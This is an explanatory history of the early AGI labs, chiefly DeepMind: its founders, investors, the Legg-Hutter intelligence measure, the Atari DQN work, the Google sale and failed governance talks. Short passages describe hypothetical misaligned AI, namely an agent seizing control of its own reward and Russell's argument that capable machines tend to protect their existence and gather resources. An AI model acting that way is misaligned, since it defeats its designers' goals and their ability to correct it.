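# The early AGI labs of the 2010s: DeepMind, OpenAI and others, their money and missions, and their effect on AI safety

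## What artificial general intelligence meant in 2010, and who wanted to build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Between 2010 and 2018 a handful of organisations were founded with AGI as their stated goal. The best known are DeepMind, which Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, and OpenAI, which a group of researchers and technology investors founded in San Francisco in 2015. Most AI researchers at the time thought the goal premature. Several of the founders and funders worried that success might be disastrous, and this worry shaped the labs' missions, sale terms, charters and boards.

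Nearly all the AI that worked in 2010 was "narrow". Engineers had made real progress on single tasks such as chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting, but, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* explains, the skill of such systems doesn't extend beyond the task they were built for. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

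### An old ambition with a new name

The ambition to build AGI was as old as the field, but early forecasts had given it a bad name, so a young researcher in 2000 had good career reasons to work on something smaller. American Heritage (2001) recalled that in 1967 Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, expected the problem to be substantially solved within a generation. Around the same time, Herbert Simon promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1982 Minsky was describing AI as one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

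People who still wanted to build AI at or beyond the human level needed a name for it. *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, an August 2011 post by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, describes how they got one. In about 2002, Goertzel was editing a book on such AI with Cassio Pennachin. He knew their working title, "Real AI", would annoy people, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but used it. Some years later he learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in a 1997 article about future technologies and their dangers.

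The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil preferred the obvious alternative, "strong AI". Goertzel objected that it implied everyone else's systems were weak, and that philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He admitted that his own term was flawed too, since no real system is totally general. The term is still vague. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that some prominent computer scientists think large language models have already reached AGI, while others cannot say what would count.

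The subject was still not respectable under its new name. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, helped organise a workshop on human-level AI at the field's main conference in the mid-2000s. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, he recalls that the topic was controversial and that only a very small group worked on it. Legg used to raise AGI and its dangers in job interviews at DeepMind to see how candidates reacted, and he told TIME in 2023 that many found it "completely bonkers". By Legg's account, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most decorated researchers in the field, thought his forecasts were pretty crazy until they changed their minds in 2023.

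Investors had their own reasons to stay away. A venture capitalist wants to know what a company will sell and when, and Neuron Makers, an unsigned web history, fairly points out that "solve intelligence" specifies neither. Goertzel's experience is consistent with this. His company, Novamente, could pay for only a little general research, using money from applied projects for customers.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

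*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls for a precise definition of intelligence because, without one, nobody can tell whether a general AI project is making progress. Legg, who listed DeepMind as his affiliation on the paper, had in mind a definition he had worked out four years earlier with Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor in Switzerland. Legg and Hutter had collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

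An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment, such as a chess game or a maze, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 showing how well things are going. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers call this set-up reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The definition covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward over all time never exceeds 1. The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, written V, therefore lies between 0 and 1.

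There are infinitely many such environments, so a plain average over them does not exist. Some must count for more than others, and the definition gives more weight to simple ones. The complexity K of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. (A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short loop prints it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no such shortcut.) Each extra bit halves the weight. The intelligence of agent π is then the weighted sum of its expected rewards:

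$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Suppose there were only two environments, one easy to describe (K = 2, weight 1/4) and one more complex (K = 5, weight 1/32). A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A generalist that earns 0.6 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one scores 0.6/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.16, five times as much. Deep Blue scores low over the full, infinite set of environments for the same reason. It earns a great deal in one fairly complex environment and next to nothing elsewhere, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. The top scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected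 reward, but no computer can run it.

*Universal Intelligence* justifies giving simple environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that shares our preference for simplicity will do well in worlds weighted towards simplicity. The No Free Lunch theorems show, roughly, that no learner beats any other when every possible world counts equally, and *Universal Intelligence* replies only that its worlds do not count equally. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A reader who agrees with that paper needs another way to set the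 weights, because the measure is undefined without them.

The definition also has limits that matter for the labs' later history. It cannot be used directly as a test, because no program can calculate K exactly. K also depends slightly on the choice of programming language, which may be enough to reverse the order of environments with K values as close as 2 and 5. The definition ignores how much computation an agent uses, so an absurdly large table of prepared answers would score as well as an elegant algorithm. Understanding and consciousness count only if they improve performance, which Legg and Hutter were happy to accept, since they wanted machines that work. The formula also doesn't specify a human-level score, so a lab could not use it to tell when it had reached human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter suspected that people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not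 score especially well.

The omission that matters most for safety is that the formula accepts any reward from the environment, harmless or not. A very high score means that an agent is good at getting what its reward favours, which may not be something anyone should want. Legg and Hutter noticed a related problem, that an agent in control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, much as a person might take drugs. They dealt with this by placing the reward outside the agent's control, but nothing guarantees that a real machine's reward will stay there.

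### The circle around the Singularity Institute

Before 2010, the people who took AGI seriously were few enough to know one another, and many of them had dealings with a small American nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its name came from "the singularity", the writer Vernor Vinge's term for the moment when machines smarter than people make the future impossible to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

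The institute at first intended to build AI itself. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the missions the institute declared on its tax forms. The first was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "friendly" meant safe for humanity. From 2007 the institute wanted to develop safe AGI and foster a community of researchers around it. In 2010 it added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. By 2013 its main purpose was research to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence turned out well, and it would build such an intelligence only "as necessary".

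The Singularity Institute's most public activity was the Singularity Summit, a conference held every year from 2006 to 2012, first at Stanford University and later elsewhere in the San Francisco Bay Area and in New York. Scientists, entrepreneurs and rich enthusiasts could discuss a subject there that most universities and investment firms would not. The Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, held annually since 2008, was for a more technical audience, and its organisers included Hutter and Goertzel.

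The money came from a few people. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the institute's board of advisors that February. Five years later, Jaan Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched donations of up to $125,000. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes Tallinn as a developer of Skype and Kazaa. As of April 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists total donations of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 from Tallinn. These sums are small by the standards of technology investment, but both men later invested in DeepMind too.

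Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, and Legg won a $10,000 prize from the institute for his doctoral work. Timelines notes that Tallinn discussed the institute's merits in 2011 with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that Dario Amodei was on the first call. Amodei later worked at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic.

### Two shared beliefs and a quarrel

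Many in this circle believed that AGI was feasible within decades. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the literature, put the common range at twenty to one hundred years. Legg was at the early end. In a June 2011 interview on the discussion site LessWrong, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The 2028 date came from his reading of a book by Kurzweil about a decade earlier rather than from the latest results.

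They also believed that AGI could be catastrophic. The worst cases are called existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, later summarized the argument in a passage that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces. Human values are very hard to pin down, so the goals that designers give a machine may not match them. A sufficiently capable machine, even without malice or consciousness, will also tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. AI safety is the wider work of preventing serious harm from AI, including loss of human control. When asked how likely extinction was within a year or so of human-level AI if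 people built it badly, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

Legg said in 2009 that people at the institute thought AGI was so dangerous that only a single coordinated effort, aiming at a provably correct design, could be safe. On that view, anyone without such a design should hold off. Goertzel publicly disagreed in October 2010 and kept working on AGI. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AGI would probably end the human race.

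Legg accepted the danger of AGI but still wanted to build it. He thought that betting everything on one tightly constrained project would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams, develop general ideas about safety in the background, and turn to making the design as safe as possible once a team made serious progress. In a 2011 interview, he argued that abstract analysis of a human-level AI's safety would be shaky because researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how such an AI would work. One LessWrong reader objected that people could study a space of designs, and check that it was safe, without trying to build an AGI.

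The objection has merit, and Legg's plan had another weakness. It left the hardest safety work until a team was close to success, when a race to build AGI first would give each developer reason to spend less on safety so as not to fall behind. Legg, who by then had been DeepMind's chief scientist for about a year, himself warned that companies or governments might start an arms race if they began to panic in secret. Openness, meaning the publication of research, code or trained models, lets outsiders check a developer's work but also helps rivals catch up. A lab can also be partly open, publishing its papers while keeping its code and models private.

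## The founding of DeepMind and its first investors, 2010 to 2013

In 2009 Legg proposed a parent organisation with several competing teams. He never set it up, and in 2010 he helped found a single company that would try to build AGI itself. *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, from Companies House, the UK's company register, shows that the company began as a shell called Friars 2022 Limited and took the name DeepMind on 15 November 2010. By early December, Demis Hassabis was a director and Mustafa Suleyman was the company secretary.

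Much of what outsiders know about the founders' intentions comes from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Mallaby had unusual access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* mentions more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and interviews with his rivals, business partners and estranged co-founder. *The Infinity Man*, a review of the book, is admiring but suggests that Mallaby may have become a little too close to his subject. The book's account of motives relies heavily on Hassabis's memory of what he was thinking fifteen years earlier. The money is easier to check, because British companies have to file records of their directors and shares.

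### The three founders

Hassabis was a chess master at thirteen and the lead programmer of a best-selling computer game, *Theme Park*, at seventeen. After studying computer science at Cambridge, he started a games studio, Elixir, in 1998 with a university friend, David Silver. Its flagship game was supposed to simulate a whole Eastern European country with about a million citizens, each with their own beliefs and daily routine. The version released in 2003 took place in a single city, and the studio closed in 2005. Mallaby attributes this partly to Hassabis's powers of persuasion. The engineers learned that he wouldn't accept a no, so they stopped telling him what they couldn't do, a risk that potential investors in his next company had to consider.

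Hassabis then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). He studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory, and found that they also had trouble imagining new experiences. The brain seemed to use stored experience to simulate what might happen next, and Hassabis thought a general AI would have to do something similar.

Hassabis met Legg in 2009 at UCL, where both were researchers. Legg had been a software engineer until 2003, when, TIME reports, he took his own forecast of human-level AI seriously enough to go back to university. By the time they met, he was also lecturing on how such AI might go wrong. On 31 October 2009 he spoke to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*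 (Wood, 2009) records the argument of his last slide.

Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would manage a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. He therefore expected many groups to be working on brain-like AGI, and the ones with promising results to get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. A program almost at human level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on a supercomputer, and nobody could predict what it would do. Legg expected that there would still be no practical theory of how to make such a system friendly.

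Some of this proved correct. The first exaflop supercomputer, a thousand times faster than a petaflop machine, arrived in 2022, and there was still no practical theory of friendly AI. But the most capable systems of the early 2020s were language models, which companies trained in data centres on huge amounts of text, and none became superintelligent overnight by moving to a bigger computer.

Wood saw no good response to the scenario. Moving researchers from AGI to safety looked very hard, because they worked independently in many countries, and hoping that AGI would take longer seemed reckless. One reader replied that people could probably make AI friendly only once they understood AGI, which might be too late. Legg had made a similar case against abstract safety analysis. If this argument is right, a person who cares about safety has a reason to work in the lab that designs AGI, but every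 worried researcher can also use it as an excuse to start a lab.

Suleyman had no technical training. He was a friend of Hassabis's family who had dropped out of Oxford at nineteen to help start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. He then worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London and co-founded a consultancy that applied conflict resolution to social problems. Hassabis reportedly pitched the company to him over a game of poker. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) credits Suleyman with helping to launch DeepMind and with finding practical uses for its research, such as saving energy in Google's data centres.

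### The mission and the plan for a single lab

Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* gives the company's mission as "solve intelligence and use that to solve everything else". The second half of the slogan helps explain why DeepMind planned to do research without selling products. If a general problem-solver is coming, building a narrow product first takes good researchers away from something far more valuable. The drawback is that investors have no sales figures by which to judge the work's progress, and DeepMind seems to have had no revenue before Google bought it.

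*The Infinity Man* quotes Hassabis telling Mallaby that he started a company only because academia wouldn't have given him the resources. He also said that AGI was too big to belong to any company or set of owners and that humanity should run it, though he didn't know through which institutions. His reasons for wanting AGI were close to religious, and he described science to Mallaby as a way of reading the mind of God.

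According to Mallaby, Hassabis also imagined that for the final stage he would gather elite scientists at a secluded research centre, where they would do nothing but finish a safe superintelligence. One model was the Manhattan Project, which designed the atomic bomb in secret at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Another was *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who trains on a space station to save the human race. Hassabis didn't belong to the circle around the Singularity Institute, but he shared its assumption that a "singleton", a single project without serious rivals, had the best chance of being safe.

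There is a good argument for gathering the best researchers in one lab. A lab with no close rivals can take as long as it likes to test a system, and can stop if the tests go badly. There is also less risk that a careless team elsewhere will build AGI first.

However, this plan works only if the lab is well ahead, knows that it is, and can persuade talented people to join it rather than compete with it. That was easier to imagine in 2010, when hardly anyone else was trying. Even then the Manhattan Project was a doubtful model, because it had a government's money and wartime secrecy, and its scientists didn't get to decide how the government used the bomb. A start-up must keep convincing investors that it is making progress, and its demonstrations also show potential rivals that the goal may be within reach. Outsiders would also have to trust one small group with a technology that its own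 chief scientist thought might kill everyone, and seclusion would make that group hard to check.

### Who paid

DeepMind found its first major investor, Peter Thiel, through Legg's contacts. *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography, retells how Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Yudkowsky's help is striking given how the Singularity Institute, which he founded, viewed such projects.

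According to Pulse, Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted DeepMind to move from London to Silicon Valley. Hassabis refused. He thought Europe had plenty of academic talent that nobody was using, and he eventually persuaded Thiel to accept London. Mallaby writes that AGI's unpopularity was part of its appeal to Thiel, who liked to back ideas that most people thought were wrong.

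*Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a blogger's reconstruction of DeepMind's share ownership, puts the total raised in three rounds before the sale at £42 million. The dates of the share issues come from Companies House, which also records an earlier issue in December 2010.

| Round | Shares issued | Sum raised | Investors known to have joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (series A) | 25 February 2011 | £2 million | Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm |
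| Second (series B) | 28 December 2011 to 24 February 2012 | £15 million | Jaan Tallinn's investment fund, among others |
| Third (series C) | 2013, with the last issue on 2 December | £25 million | Tallinn's fund, among others |

By late 2012, Mallaby reports, Thiel had decided against investing more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. "Too mainstream" is an odd complaint, since many researchers still thought AGI a crazy subject.

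Elon Musk, who knew Thiel from PayPal, also bought shares. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, *Elon Musk*, puts his investment at $5 million and says he wanted to monitor the lab's work. Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and the American entrepreneur Scott Banister also invested before the sale. How much each of them invested, and in which round, is less clear. Musk and Thiel also backed Vicarious, a smaller American lab with a similar aim.

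Hassabis started with about 80% of the company, by the blogger's reckoning, and the funding rounds reduced his share to 21%. At the time of the sale in January 2014, Thiel's Founders Fund held 27% and Musk 3%, according to the filings that Pulse analysed. Suleyman had 5% and Legg between 4% and 5%, so the three founders together held nearly 31%. The headline that Thiel's fund owned more than the founders is therefore true only if each founder is counted separately. At the reported price of $600 million, the fund's shares were worth about $164 million.

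In 2015, when Google owned DeepMind, the company spent £44.3 million on staff, more than it had raised in all its years of independence.

### What a worried investor could do

Tallinn's case is the best test of the idea that people who feared AGI gained influence over it by investing. He was already giving money to the Singularity Institute. He has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, though some accounts name him with Thiel as an original funder, and that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Companies House records are consistent with this, as they show that he joined the board in January 2012, in the middle of the second round.

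Tallinn's 1% holding was too small to block anything in a shareholders' vote. His seat on the board gave him more influence, because he could see the company's plans, question the people running it and vote on board decisions. But Legg and Suleyman became directors in the same month, and with Hassabis they could outvote Tallinn and Luke Nosek, the director from Founders Fund, by three to two.

A DeepMind spokesperson later told reporters that the founders had always held a majority on the board. This seems to conflict with the register for most of 2011, when Hassabis was the only founder among three directors. The other two were Nosek and David Gammon, who left when the board changed in January 2012. The company's rules may have given Hassabis extra votes, or the spokesperson may have meant only the later board.

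British company law further limits what a worried director can do. Directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, although they must also consider its effect on the wider community. Tallinn could argue for more safety research, but he would have had a much harder time justifying a vote to stop the main research on the grounds that it was too successful.

That left persuasion, and its effects are hard to detect because the founders already took the danger seriously. Six months before Tallinn joined the board, Legg had publicly called AI the biggest risk of the century. According to Mallaby, Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders when the company later pressed Google to accept a safety board.

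Large investors mattered more, mainly through how they used their money. Thiel's decision to stop investing made it harder for DeepMind to stay independent and helped push it towards the sale to Google. Musk tried and failed to buy the company, and his 3% stake gave him no power to block the sale. He may have helped Google notice DeepMind, since Mallaby describes him boasting about his investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders.

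People who feared AGI probably had their greatest effect on DeepMind at the beginning. *Two great recent startup stories* notes that few venture capitalists would consider funding such a company in 2010, so Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel mattered a great deal. DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere, but if not, those who feared AGI did more to speed it up by making that introduction than to make it safer by holding shares.

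### Legg's milestone and the Atari games

Legg described his views most fully in the June 2011 LessWrong interview in which he gave his dates for human-level AI. He ranked an engineered pathogen close behind AI among the century's risks. He thought a machine was unlikely to make people suffer for long, because one that decided to get rid of humanity would do it efficiently. He also doubted that a human-level system would immediately redesign itself into something much smarter. He thought the people who understood it would probably scale it up first, and that it might then start to improve itself, either very fast or hardly at all. He wanted far more money for work on AI risk, but thought the main obstacle was a culture that treated the subject as fringe.

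That December he made a forecast that was easier to check. He expected to see an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. The closest match is probably DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm, but could not process sound. It came out in 2022, more than two years after his deadline.

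The interviewer had also asked what milestone would show that human-level AI was within five years. Legg replied that it would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's best-known early project attempted the first of these with 1970s and 1980s games for the Atari 2600 console.

Games were a sensible choice for a lab with little money. A computer can play them quickly and cheaply, and the score provides a reward, so nobody has to label data. A varied set of games is also a rough, practical version of the "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. In his 2009 lecture, Legg had already described a program that taught itself noughts and crosses and a simple Pac-Man without knowing the rules. The Atari games were much harder because the program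 would see only the screen.

In December 2013, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hassabis's old partner David Silver, presented their system in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The system became known as the deep Q-network, or DQN. It shrinks each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four images, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. A neural network takes in this stack and produces a number, called Q, for each possible joystick action. Q is the network's estimate of the total future reward if the player takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The system usually picks the action with the highest Q, but sometimes it picks at random to test whether another action works better.

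At first the estimates are worthless, and nobody tells the network the right values. It improves them by comparing each estimate with a slightly better informed one, which it can make a moment later. Suppose the system is in situation s, takes action a, receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′. The training procedure then calculates a target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

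The last term is the network's estimate for the best action a′ in the new situation. The discount γ, set at 0.99, reduces a reward's value by 1% for each step of delay, so a point a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of a point now. The procedure adjusts the network's weights to bring the old estimate Q(s, a) closer to the target.

Suppose that in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the network gives "move left" a value of 2. The move earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 3. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, which is higher than 2, so the network's estimate for "move left" goes up. The target is still partly an estimate, but it includes a real reward. Over millions of such steps, the values of earlier moves come to reflect the later rewards they made possible.

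DQN keeps a memory of its most recent million experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. At each step it trains on a small random sample from this memory, which mixes old and new situations and lets it learn from the same experience many times. Learning only from each moment as it happened would work badly, because successive screens are nearly identical. A player that started to favour moving left would soon see only the left side of the screen and forget how to handle the right. The technique, called experience replay, dates from the early 1990s. It suited Hassabis's interest in the hippocampus, which also seems to replay recent experience during rest.

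DQN used the same network design and settings for all seven games in the 2013 paper. It did better than earlier learning methods on six and beat an expert human player on three: *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*. In *Breakout* it averaged 168 points against the human's 31. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game that rewards planning further ahead, it averaged 1,705 against the human's 28,010.

In February 2015 the journal *Nature* published a stronger version, tested on 49 games. The main addition was a second copy of the network that calculated the targets and was updated only occasionally, so that the targets didn't shift with every adjustment. The new DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. In *Breakout* it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball around behind it. It scored nothing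 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player earns no points until completing a long sequence of correct moves, which random experimenting almost never produces.

DQN didn't meet Legg's milestone, because the researchers trained a new network for each game and nothing it learned in one could help it in another. But the same program could learn dozens of games from only the screen and the score, which was rare evidence that a general method could work. The 2013 results reportedly convinced Google that a company with no products was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Google had owned DeepMind for a year by the time the *Nature* paper came out.

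## DeepMind's sale to Google and the attempts at independent oversight, 2013 to 2023

DeepMind's Atari program attracted buyers just as the company was struggling to afford to stay independent. The company sold nothing, its research needed more computers every year, and Thiel had stopped investing. The big technology companies had also begun to compete for the few people who understood neural networks. In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton auctioned a company consisting of himself and two of his students. According to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021), DeepMind joined the bidding but could offer only its own shares, and soon dropped out. Google won with $44 million. DeepMind might also lose its existing researchers to companies that could pay such prices.

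### The sale and its conditions

Larry Page wanted to buy DeepMind for Google, and Mark Zuckerberg wanted it for Facebook. Hassabis has said in interviews that Page asked him why he would spend years building a business rich enough to pay for AGI when Google already was one. According to Metz, Facebook's offer would have made the founders richer, but Zuckerberg wouldn't agree to an ethics board. If Metz is right, the founders gave up money for a promise of oversight, which is decent evidence that they cared about it.

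Musk thought Page was too relaxed about the dangers of AI and tried to put together his own bid. According to Isaacson's biography, Musk and Luke Nosek, the DeepMind director from Thiel's fund, shut themselves in a closet at a party in Los Angeles and argued with Hassabis over Skype for about an hour. Musk told him that Page shouldn't control the future of AI. But Musk couldn't match Google's computers or income, and a sale to him would also have put the lab under one very rich man's control.

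Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. It didn't announce a price, but press reports put it between $400 million and $650 million, roughly six to nine times what investors had put in. The founders got Google to agree, as conditions of the sale, not to use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance and to set up a safety board, which the press called an ethics board, to oversee the lab's work.

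The second condition may have been stronger than it looked. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. The agreement would give a board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Neither company has published it. By Hodson's account, the founders kept a claim over AGI itself but little over anything that came before it, and someone would still have to decide when a system counted as AGI.

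Both conditions also had a weakness regardless of Google's sincerity, because they were promises to DeepMind's founders, who would work for Google after the sale. If Google broke its word, the founders could complain, sue or resign, but they could no longer refuse to sell.

### The safety board's only known meeting

The safety board is known to have met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX near Los Angeles. Google and DeepMind never published a list of members. Isaacson writes that Musk, Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn, attended.

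*Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), by Metz and three colleagues at The New York Times, describes part of the discussion. Suleyman warned that AI would put people out of work and that an angry public would turn on Google. Schmidt thought he was exaggerating, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. According to his chief of staff at the time, Musk left convinced that Google's leaders would never accept a limit on their own power.

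Four months later Musk and others announced OpenAI, and Hoffman was among its backers. Board members who were funding a competitor could hardly keep hearing about DeepMind's plans, but Google could have replaced them with people who had no stake in a rival. The board doesn't seem to have had staff, a budget, written rules or the power to delay a project, so no work at DeepMind depended on its meeting again.

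DeepMind did create one outside panel that left a public record. Its health division was building Streams, an app that alerted doctors at London's Royal Free hospital to patients with failing kidneys. In 2016 the division appointed nine unpaid reviewers under Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, and let them publish annual reports. In their 2018 report, the reviewers warned that DeepMind Health might gain too much market power and asked for a clearer account of its relationship with Google. That November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google itself, and the panel ended. Suleyman had earlier assured patients that DeepMind would never connect their data to Google's products. DeepMind replied to critics that the hospitals still controlled the data. The reviewers could embarrass the company, which the safety board never did, but they had no say in the decision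 to end the panel.

### Project Mario

Google's reorganisation seemed to offer a better opportunity. In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced a new parent company, Alphabet, which would own Google and several smaller companies with their own chief executives. If Alphabet could run its medical research as a separate company, it could do the same with DeepMind. The lab's leaders began talks about independent governance that year and called them Project Mario. Mallaby gives the fullest account in an excerpt from his biography of Hassabis that the magazine Colossus published in March 2026.

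DeepMind proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority and the two companies disagreed, each would need two of the three independents to win. A company that chose the independents and their replacements would therefore control the board. The independents would have had real power if the board could veto the release of a dangerous system, but not if it could only give advice.

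The leaders also planned to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", a name they made up that has no meaning in British law. Its legal form would be a company limited by guarantee, which many British charities use. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can buy a controlling stake. Instead, it has members, who promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails.

The global interest company form would also have freed directors from the duty to shareholders that had limited Tallinn on DeepMind's board. When a company exists for a purpose other than its members' benefit, the Companies Act 2006 requires its directors to pursue that purpose instead. A director could have voted to delay a profitable system because it was unsafe, and defended the vote as part of the job.

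DeepMind's leaders seem to have expected the plan to succeed. Business Insider reported in 2021 that they had described it to staff at a retreat in Scotland in 2017. But they also prepared for a refusal. Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards a plan to raise $5 billion, which would have let the founders leave Google and continue their work elsewhere.

DeepMind's accounts for 2018 show costs of about £570 million, or roughly $760 million. At that rate $5 billion would have lasted six or seven years, and less if spending kept growing as it had been. The founders would also have had to start almost from nothing, because Google owned DeepMind's code and name and supplied its computers. Every researcher who left would have given up a well-paid job. But most of what Google had bought was the people, so a credible threat that they would leave together gave the founders some of the bargaining power they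 had lost in the sale.

In 2018 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, which provided for $15 billion over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, about twice what DeepMind spent in 2018, so Alphabet was at least considering a very generous separation. But the money would have carried a risk, because a lab that gets nearly all its income from one company has reason to hesitate before defying it, even if the lab's constitution allows it to.

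The deal then collapsed. In December 2019, two of the most important people in the talks left their posts. Suleyman moved from DeepMind to a policy job at Google, and Page handed Alphabet to Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from the lab that year, writes that the deal failed because Pichai refused a semi-independent structure.

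In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google had called off the talks, which had lasted about six years, and that DeepMind had told its staff in April. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work instead.

### Why Google refused and why DeepMind asked

Google had sensible commercial reasons to say no. It had bought DeepMind outright and covered its losses ever since, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed. Shareholders could fairly have asked why Alphabet should spend another $15 billion on an organisation it would no longer own, and whose board might one day keep the most valuable technology in the world from it. By 2018 Google was also using neural networks in search, translation and advertising, so a board that could withhold DeepMind's research could have delayed its main products.

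There was also a public argument for refusing. Courts, regulators and shareholders can put pressure on Alphabet, whereas a self-governing board of nine might answer to nobody, and its members would have no special claim to decide what happened to AGI. Google's own experiment with outside advisers also went badly. It announced an external council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested against one of the members.

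DeepMind's main argument for independence was one Hassabis had long made, that AGI was too big for any company to own. A company in a race has reasons to release a system early, and managers who hold it back must justify the cost to their shareholders. DeepMind's leaders wanted a structure in which they could legitimately refuse to release a system. They also had more ordinary motives, since independence would have given them more power and protected their research from requests for products.

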